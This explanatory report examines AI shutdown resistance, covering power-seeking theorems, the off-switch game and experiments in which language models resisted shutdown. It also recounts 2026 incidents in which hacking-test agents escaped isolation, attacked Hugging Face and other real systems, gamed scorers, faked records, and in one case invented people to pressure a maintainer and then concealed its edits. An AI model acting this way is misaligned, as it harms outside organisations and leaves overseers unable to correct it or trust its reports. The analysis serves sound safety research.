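In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) put part of this argument in mathematical form. They used Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with a finite number of states. The agent always knows which state it is in, each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and each state gives a reward. Turner and colleagues took a set of rewards, considered every way of assigning them to the states, and asked how often the best course of action avoids shutdown.

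In a simple example, an agent can either switch itself off for good or stay on and settle in room A or room B. These three outcomes carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, which gives six possible arrangements. Switching off has the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. Staying on is best more often because it lets the agent choose between the rooms, while switching off leads to only one outcome. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, switching off would be best in only 1% of arrangements.

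The general theorem covers any set of rewards. For any one state, including "off", at least as many arrangements of those rewards favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up there. Turner and colleagues also define power as the average result an agent could achieve across a range of goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

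The theorem assumes that the agent always acts optimally. The result about shutdown also assumes that it maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so later rewards count as much as immediate ones. An agent that counted only its next reward would gain nothing from keeping its later options open. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned behaviour is rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward rather than pick an arrangement of rewards at random.

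The theorem's main limitation is that an agent pursues the rewards it has, so counting how many other arrangements of rewards would favour survival doesn't directly predict its behaviour. Thorstad illustrates this with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland replaces the single "off" state and is big enough, the same kind of count implies that most agents would go there and stay, which would make the shutdown problem absurdly easy to solve. It seems much more likely that counting states is a poor guide to what a capable agent would do, since such an agent would probably treat endless sheep-counting much like being off.

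The theorem refutes the claim that a machine would resist shutdown only if someone had programmed it to value survival, but it doesn't give the probability that a trained system will resist. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which partly defends Omohundro's idea, acknowledges that the idea often makes no prediction, because many choices don't differ clearly in how much power they bring. The paper argues that the idea predicts behaviour better when an agent has a chance of gaining nearly absolute power, a situation far from that of a household robot.

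### The off-switch game

Neither argument assumes that the person who can switch the machine off knows anything useful. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is.

Suppose a household robot is considering whether to throw out a pile of papers. Let U be the value of this action to the owner, which is positive if the papers are rubbish and negative if they are tax records. The robot has three options:

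- **Act without asking.** This is worth E[U], the average of U over the possibilities.
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Propose the action and let the owner decide.** An owner who judges perfectly allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so this is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

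E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

So deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative.

Say that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot defers to its owner and has a reason to keep its off switch working, because the owner's decision gives it information about U. It would have no similar reason to allow a lightning strike to cut its power, because a random strike carries no information about U.

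Now suppose the robot is more confident and the owner is less reliable. U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and the owner makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

- Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Switching off is still worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.25 × 20 = 6.25.

This robot throws the papers out without asking. If the owner errs with probability e, deferring is worth 9 − 11e, so the robot stops deferring once e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. The less confident robot in the first case would still defer to the same unreliable owner, because deferring would be worth 2.5. A robot certain that U was +10 would bypass the owner if there were any chance the owner would make a mistake.

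A machine is sometimes right to resist being stopped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a robot that overestimates its own judgment will also prevent a competent adult from switching it off.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure to be useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, usefulness fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is a problem for general-purpose robots. Waiting also carries no penalty in the game, whereas a self-driving car that waited for permission to brake would be unsafe.

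Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another gap in their model, which treats the person as the only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U in another way, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes later work on robots that know something the person doesn't, and reports that even robots with the right objective may then resist shutdown. In the example, the robot might have seen digital copies of the tax records and expect the owner to veto the action by mistake.

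The most important assumption is that the robot is trying to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem in itself. Omohundro's chess robot could be very unsure what its owner wanted and still have no reason to defer, because its goal gives the owner's wishes no weight.

### Four conditions for resisting shutdown

Together, these arguments imply that a goal gives a machine a reason to resist only under four conditions.

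1. **The goal reaches beyond the present task**, so that shutdown would cost the machine a lot of future success.
2. **The machine has a model of being switched off.** It must be able to predict that shutdown would prevent it from achieving the goal. *The Law of Stop*, a legal analysis of interruptible AI, argues that the ability to model a stop mechanism and act against it is what separates AI from ordinary machines, and the paper (2026) treats this as the heart of the problem.
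3. **A way to prevent shutdown is available**, and the machine can recognise it as an option.
4. **The objective does not favour accepting shutdown.** The chess robot meets this condition, while the robot in the first off-switch example doesn't.

The table applies the conditions to a robotaxi, a drone that has lost its radio link, and a language-model agent that directs a household robot.

| Condition | Robotaxi | Drone without a link | General agent directing a robot |
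|---|---|---|---|
| Goal beyond the present task | No, it plans how to finish a trip | No, its mission ends with the strike | Rarely so far, but a standing goal would qualify |
| Model of being switched off | None that Waymo has described | None known | Yes, from the text it learned from |
| Way to prevent shutdown | It could keep driving, but its planner doesn't consider this as a way to avoid shutdown | No stop command can reach it anyway | Yes, if it can change software or move the robot out of reach |
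| Objective that doesn't favour accepting shutdown | Probably, since the qualities Waymo says it rewards concern driving | Probably, since its software only finds and follows targets | Depends on its training and instructions |

The robotaxi clearly fails the first condition and appears to fail the second, so its goal gives it no reason to resist. A malfunction could still prevent it from stopping.

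The drone shows that a machine can be impossible to stop without having any reason to resist. Jamming has cut off the operator, and the software continues its approach just as it would with a working link. The people near the target are no safer for this, but the remedy is a better link or a time limit rather than a different goal.

Of the three, only the general agent could easily meet all four conditions. Suppose its goal is to keep a kitchen clean all day, and the owner switches it off at noon. If its objective counts only clean dishes, shutdown would leave dishes dirty all afternoon, so the robot would score higher by moving away from the owner. But if its objective is to do what the owner asks, being switched off is another request to follow. The fourth condition therefore matters most for this kind of robot.

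### Can designers make an objective that accepts shutdown?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, an agent that expects a better result from staying on will reliably try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. If it expects a better result from being off, it will try to get the button pressed. *The Law of Stop* adds that patience, which makes an agent more useful, can also strengthen its incentive to interfere with the button.

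Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't care about having tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this leaves out the effect of a request. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down could change what an agent expects to happen if it carries on, and the agent might also value complying. The objection is fair, but it requires the agent to give people's wishes at least some weight, which the off-switch game also assumes.

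Experiments suggest that instructions can greatly reduce a model's resistance to being shut down. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When a further instruction told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

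Google DeepMind researchers then eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply, so much of it looks like confusion between two instructions rather than a strong drive to stay on. The experiment also involved no serious harm, and the models are older than today's. But 2% is still a lot for an instruction that should override everything else.

Other researchers have tried changing the objective. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to be neutral about how long they run, while doing as well as possible in whatever time they have. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button made the game last longer. They learned to choose between short and long games at random.

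Thorstad objects that being neutral about how long they run makes agents less useful. If a longer game offers a hundred times as many coins, a neutral agent is still as likely to choose the short one. A neutral household robot might let its battery run flat as readily as recharge it, unless its designers treated recharging differently. This drawback may be acceptable for a robot whose owner is supposed to decide how long it runs.

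### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that had to destroy air defences. According to The Irish Times' *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023), he said that the drone scored points for destroying threats, but its operator sometimes told it not to, so it killed the operator. PolitiFact adds that after the drone was trained not to kill the operator, it instead destroyed the communication tower that the operator used.

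The test never happened. On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, published a correction in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and had described a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes him as saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* reports that he also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

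The story is therefore not evidence about real drones, but it illustrates the four conditions well. The imaginary drone collects points from many targets, so removing the operator lets it score on every later one. It can predict how a veto will affect its score, it has weapons, and it gets no points for obeying. If each target is worth 10 points and the operator vetoes three out of ten, the drone scores 70 points by obeying and 100 by ignoring the operator.

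The attack on the tower resembles the failures of simple fixes that Omohundro warned about. Penalizing the drone for killing its operator removes one way to avoid vetoes, but the drone still has a reason to avoid them. A better rule would award points only for targets the operator had approved, so silencing the operator would earn no points. However, the drone could then gain points by misleading the operator into approving more targets.

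The story also depends on what the drone does when it receives no signal. PolitiFact reports that a human gave the final instruction in Hamilton's account. If the drone needed that instruction to fire, destroying the tower would have stopped it from attacking anything. The story makes sense only if the drone could fire when it received no instruction. Designers of real drones also have to decide whether to allow this when they prepare for jamming.

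### Do trained systems pursue goals consistently?

Critics object that these arguments describe ideal agents, while real systems learn a mixture of habits that need not form a single goal. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the theory to trained systems by assuming that every reward function that fits the training is equally likely. Under that assumption, most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown in an unfamiliar situation.

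Thorstad considers this assumption implausible. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never come across one. If training works like that, a system that has learned to accept shutdown in many situations will probably accept it in a new one.

Thorstad also tested a well-known example by Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to find a quick cure for cancer gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, the model rejected it on moral grounds. This is good evidence that language models take instructions less literally than the chess robot does. But the tests of hazardous instructions in simulated homes showed that it is harder for a model to act on the right answer than to give it.

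Omohundro answers the objection about consistency by arguing that inconsistent preferences harm the system that has them. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste resources traveling in circles, and a competitor could exploit it. He admits that competition corrects only the inconsistencies that somebody exploits, but expects a self-improving system to find and remove the rest itself. That may be true of a system that can redesign itself, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a robot whose manufacturer decides when to retrain it.

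Another reply is that the mathematics doesn't require perfect choices. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the power-seeking theorem to a wide range of decision procedures, including imperfect ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 thesis, applies this to trained systems, but it predicts power-seeking only "insofar as" their learned behaviour optimises the reward they were trained on. The critics question how far it does.

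Resistance can be dangerous even when it is inconsistent. If owners switch off 1,000 robots every evening and each robot resists 1% of the time, about ten will resist each evening. A system with no stable goal may therefore still need a reliable off switch, although it is less likely to carry out a long plan to stay on.

### How strong is the incentive from a limited goal?

Another objection is that most machines' goals are too limited for any of this to matter. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves it searches. Guarding the power cable isn't a chess move, so the program would never evaluate it, however much computing power it had. This argument is convincing for AlphaGo and good for robotaxis, which choose among paths along a road. It doesn't work for an agent that can write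 and run its own programs, because those programs could affect the computer the agent runs on.

Even a general agent may have only a small task, however. Russell's answer is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so even a short errand gives a machine some reason to stay on. The question is how strong that reason is. A machine that maximises its results gains from preventing shutdown if

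p × V > c,

where p is the chance that someone would otherwise switch it off, V is what it would lose, and c is the cost of preventing the shutdown.

Suppose a robot's goal is to complete one ten-minute chore, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. Disabling the switch would save 0.001 chores on average. If doing so took six seconds, the robot would lose 0.01 chores' worth of time, ten times the benefit, so it would do better to ignore the switch.

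Now suppose the robot has a standing goal of completing as many chores as possible in a year, and it completes 30 a day. If its owner plans to switch it off for good after six months, it would complete about 5,500 fewer chores, so spending six seconds to prevent the shutdown would be well worth it.

Limited goals therefore greatly reduce the incentive to resist being stopped, but they don't remove it. If disabling the switch took a twentieth of a second, the robot would have a reason to do it even for the single chore. Designers can keep V small by giving robots short tasks, and raise c by putting the switch where the robot's software can't reach it.

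## Which AI systems have acted outside human control so far?

The clearest cases come from tests of software agents' hacking skills. An agent has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves it got in. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that some of the agents they were testing had gone beyond the practice computers and attacked real systems or tried to deceive real people.

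In the largest case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and outside researchers at METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report* describe the other two cases.

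| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal the agents had | Find flags, using one specified flaw in each program | Find flags in the networks of fictional companies | Solve a challenge on a simulated network |
| What they did beyond it | Contacted one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face and other systems | Broke into the systems of three real organisations | Took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations |
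| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security monitoring | Anthropic, when it reviewed old test records | AISI's security monitoring |
| How it ended | Many runs stopped for unknown reasons, Hugging Face shut out the rest, and OpenAI later halted the tests | One agent stopped by itself; Anthropic halted all its hacking tests after finding the records | AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert |
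| Safeguards during the test | Reduced | Usual filters and monitoring off | Filters off and internet access on, both deliberately |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, intending to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. Some of the agents later took part in an attack. About 95% of those ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

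Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. One agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a part of OpenAI's systems that other agents could read. Other agents replied there, and they began using it as a message board. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

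METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, although Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it.

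The two motives overlapped. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had found its flag, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without the attack. They acted on what they expected the scorer to do, which is good evidence that their behaviour was goal-directed.

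Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote in its working reasoning, which METR could read, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data. But over 90% of the agents already established on the board joined the attack. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

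Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own run, so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. Many of these volunteers had already concluded that they would fail their own task, so they had little to lose by stopping. Their behavior therefore may not contradict Omohundro's argument that a goal-directed machine will try to stay switched on.

METR's investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could study and could remove confidential details from their report. Because the transcripts were so long, the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR admits it can't rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records of the agents' own commands, though the ones METR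 found were small tests meant to fool the scorer. These problems make the exact counts uncertain, but there is no doubt that the attack happened. Hugging Face separately recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

### Eleven days without supervision

OpenAI could have stopped the attack earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet during training. On 4 July, heavy agent activity made part of OpenAI's systems unavailable. The staff who dealt with the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, accidentally wiped the earlier message board, and let the tests restart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several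 such signs and failed to act on them.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Some of them then gained full control of a group of research computers on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 11 days after the new message board appeared, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it requested cancellation of the credentials its agents had used and was told they had already been cancelled.

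For 11 days, nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. The company could still end the runs, and eventually did, so this was not a loss of control in the strict sense.

OpenAI had reduced its safeguards so that the test would show what the models could do. It also had not applied its software for monitoring models' written reasoning to these tests. The company claims that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* likewise claims that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after it had learned what to look for and used that knowledge to improve its monitoring.

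### Anthropic's and AISI's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But they did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

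The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. It published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. The third model, which Anthropic has not released, stopped after concluding that its target was real.

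The model that stopped was also the newest. Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better, but admits that three cases without experimental controls can't establish this. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that the company disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access in September.

AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

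In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI acted quickly after its alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

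### Reports since September

There may have been many more incidents. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may turn out to be minor, so the figure is not a count of break-ins.

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of those incidents public, IBTimes UK reports. It also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its isolated environment and used an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened.

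No court has tested these allegations, and the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and argues that every major developer faces such risks, according to the business news site Inc. Russia. OpenAI has agreed to let METR, Apollo Research and two other research groups examine its internal systems. Their reviews should produce better evidence than the company's own disclosures, although OpenAI can still withhold material.

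### Have robots done anything similar?

A robot that fails at its task differs from one that pursues it past a limit people have set. The self-driving car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco failed at its task because it did not detect that she was underneath. A robot equivalent of the Hugging Face attack would be a robotaxi that recognised a school bus's stop arm and drove past anyway to finish its trip sooner.

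It can be hard to tell from outside why an AI system acted as it did. When one of Waymo's cars in Austin stopped briefly for a school bus and then drove on while a student was crossing, it may have misread the scene, or its training may have given too little weight to the rule about stopping for school buses. The car would have moved the same way in either case, so an investigator would need its internal records to find out. The reported attack by Russian V2U drones on a group that included civilians is even less clear, because any limits the drones' designers set are not public.

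None of these is a clear case of a robot knowingly going past a limit. But they are only a few well-known failures, so they don't show that no such case exists. Looking for one would take a systematic search of crash reports, recalls and injury records. Even if that search found nothing, it would be fairly weak evidence that there are no such cases, because a crash report may record what a car hit and how fast it was going without explaining why its software chose that path. The software agents' motives became known largely because the models wrote out their reasoning and the companies kept it.

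Such cases are also likely to be rarer among today's robots. A robotaxi plans only seconds ahead and chooses among paths along a road, so it has few ways to get around a rule. Robots directed by language models have more options, but in published experiments they have mostly worked for minutes at a time. Nobody has reported giving thousands of them impossible tasks for days with their safeguards reduced. If no robot has yet behaved like OpenAI's agents, that may be because robots have had less opportunity, not because having a body makes a machine more obedient.

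### Faulty tests or persistent agents?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not pursue what its makers intend. A lot of evidence supports this view. All three organisations had asked their agents to hack something and had removed safeguards that customers' agents normally have. Anthropic gave its models false information about the internet and no limits on where to look for the flag. AISI did not tell its agents to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules.

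OpenAI's follow-up test is the strongest evidence for blaming the model's setup. OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the company's systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

But faulty arrangements don't explain why many of OpenAI's agents continued after recognising a limit. They also don't explain every run at AISI, where some agents went beyond the task even though they had the instructions to solve it properly. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, so part of the cause lay in the model itself. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security.

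The two explanations are compatible, because the faults gave the agents an opportunity and training had made some of them likely to take it. None of the three organisations found an agent that had started with a goal of its own. The agents were trying to complete tasks that people had given them, so the incidents are evidence only about how agents pursue assigned goals.

Even so, some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Two-thirds of the 100 agents in METR's sample showed an interest in such resources. This is close to what Omohundro predicted, since access to more computers helps with almost any hacking task. One of METR's investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The agents' behaviour justifies calling it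 a warning, but nobody can know whether another will come before something worse happens.

The incidents matter more for ordinary use if agents with normal safeguards often face similar pressure. Customers also give agents impossible tasks, wrong information and more access than they intended. Suppose an agent without safeguards attacked outside systems in 1% of very difficult tasks, and normal safeguards cut that to 0.01%. If a company's agents attempted a million such tasks a day, they would still carry out about 100 attacks daily. These rates are invented, and most customers' tasks don't involve hacking, so the real number could be far lower. But a 100-fold reduction would not by itself make such attacks rare when companies run agents on a very large scale.

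## Can people stop robots that are already in use?

A robot can be hard to stop even if it has no reason to resist. The stop button may be out of reach, the radio link may fail, or the robot may be in a place where standing still is dangerous.

### Five ways to stop a robot

| Method | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop button | A person within reach | The person gets there too late, or the robot falls when its motors lose power |
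| Limits on force, speed and area | Working sensors and, for area limits, an accurate position | A weak push with a sharp object still injures, or a robot that has lost its position crosses the boundary |
| Safe stop by the vehicle itself | Power, working brakes and steering, and somewhere to pull over | The car stops in a traffic lane |
| Remote assistance | A radio link and a free member of staff | The link drops, or the answer comes late or is wrong |
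| Order to a whole fleet | A link to every robot and someone with authority to send the order | The company decides too late, or a faulty order reaches every robot |

A well-made emergency stop button works even if the electricity fails. The motors run only while a circuit is complete, and pressing the button breaks the circuit, so a cut cable stops the machine too. Some machines lose power immediately, while others brake first and cut the power once they are still, which is gentler but requires a working braking system.

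Limits on a robot's force don't depend on anyone reacting in time, but they can give false confidence. Suppose a household robot can push with at most 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg bag. A push that hard from a padded palm of 50 square centimetres is an unpleasant shove. If the robot is holding a knife with a tip of one square millimetre, the same push produces 5,000 times the pressure.

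A Level 4 car has no driver to take over, so it must reach a safe stop by itself. Remote staff can help it move again, but they advise the car rather than steer it, so this doesn't always work. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department, told a city hearing that firefighters can't always reach Waymo by phone. Even when they do, remote staff sometimes can't move the car, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

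### Why stopping can be dangerous

A robot vacuum cleaner is safe almost anywhere once its motors stop. At worst, someone trips over it.

A walking humanoid needs power to stay upright, so it should crouch or sit before its motors switch off. That takes a few seconds, which is too long if the robot has trapped someone's fingers. Designers therefore need at least two kinds of stop, one that freezes or releases the arms at once and another that lowers the body.

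A robotaxi that stops on a motorway is in danger from the traffic behind it. A driver at 110 km/h needs roughly 113 metres to stop on a dry road, including about 46 metres travelled during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. If the robotaxi has stopped just beyond a bend and other drivers can see only 80 metres ahead, even an alert driver cannot stop in time. The robotaxi may be safer continuing slowly to the next exit if its sensors and steering still work.

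If a drone with rotors switches off in the air, it falls on whatever is below. A civilian drone that loses its link can hover, fly home or land, whereas some military drones continue to their target. A drone can hover only until its battery runs low, and it needs a clear patch of ground to land. So each machine needs its own way of stopping, and the same machine often needs different ones in different places.

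### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation caused a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Some of Waymo's cars waited at dark traffic lights for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that the first lights failed at about noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. It said that requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level at around 5 p.m., and staff took longer to answer.

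During a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo began returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars. At 8:24 p.m., the co-chief executive told Lurie that all the locations he had reported were clear.

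Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. Only 829 Waymo cars drove there that afternoon and evening, so KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, seem to have mistaken stops for cars when they describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. That leaves at most 63 stops, which matches SFCTA's count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

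Waymo also points out that the total includes routine stops, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. That is a fair point, but the worst harm came from very few cars. SFCTA reports that at least three hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The emergency services also struggled to reach Waymo. City staff called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

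Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which could have disconnected cars from remote staff. Waymo instead blames the surge in requests, and its timeline supports this, because the cars coped for hours before the queue formed. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, likewise called the incident an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

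William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had not needed confirmation from remote staff. They would have moved sooner, but a car that misjudges a dark junction may drive into crossing traffic. The value of the check therefore depends on how often remote staff correct a car's mistake, and Waymo did not give that figure in its accounts of the power cut.

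Waymo has since loosened the check. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced it out of caution early in its deployment and was adapting it to a larger fleet. Staff can mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for help less often. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights also triggers an internal alert.

These changes deal with power cuts but not with every emergency. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November, when a storm flooded streets that the cars could not get through. After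 the July jam, Lurie asked the state to make companies prove before deployment that they could handle large crowds, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026).

### How many helpers does a fleet need?

If a hypothetical fleet had 3,000 cars and each needed one minute of help an hour, that would keep 50 people busy on average.

If all the cars send a request at once, the last one waits about an hour. To start on every request within five minutes, the company would need 500 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

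A queue can also form without every car asking at once. If 800 of the cars were in a blacked-out district and each needed a one-minute answer every ten minutes, they alone would keep 80 people busy. With 50 people on duty, the queue would grow by 30 requests every minute until the cars stopped asking or more staff arrived.

According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to say at the March 2026 hearing how many remote operators the company had for each car. KQED reported 70 operators for a fleet of about 3,000, but it is unclear whether that was the whole workforce or the number on duty at one time.

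Reducing the number of questions is much cheaper than hiring hundreds of people to answer them. When Waymo marks a district as blacked out, one decision replaces hundreds of answers, but a mistake in that decision affects every car in the district.

### When a whole fleet fails

More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan failed more abruptly, halting on the evening of 31 March 2026 because of what police called a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and passengers were afraid to get out. Police reported no injuries.

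Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports more specifically that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers, which triggered a safety procedure that made them stop where they were. It adds that other vehicles hit some of them from behind, and that one passenger was stuck for nearly two hours because neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought help. This explanation is not an official finding, but it fits what passengers described.

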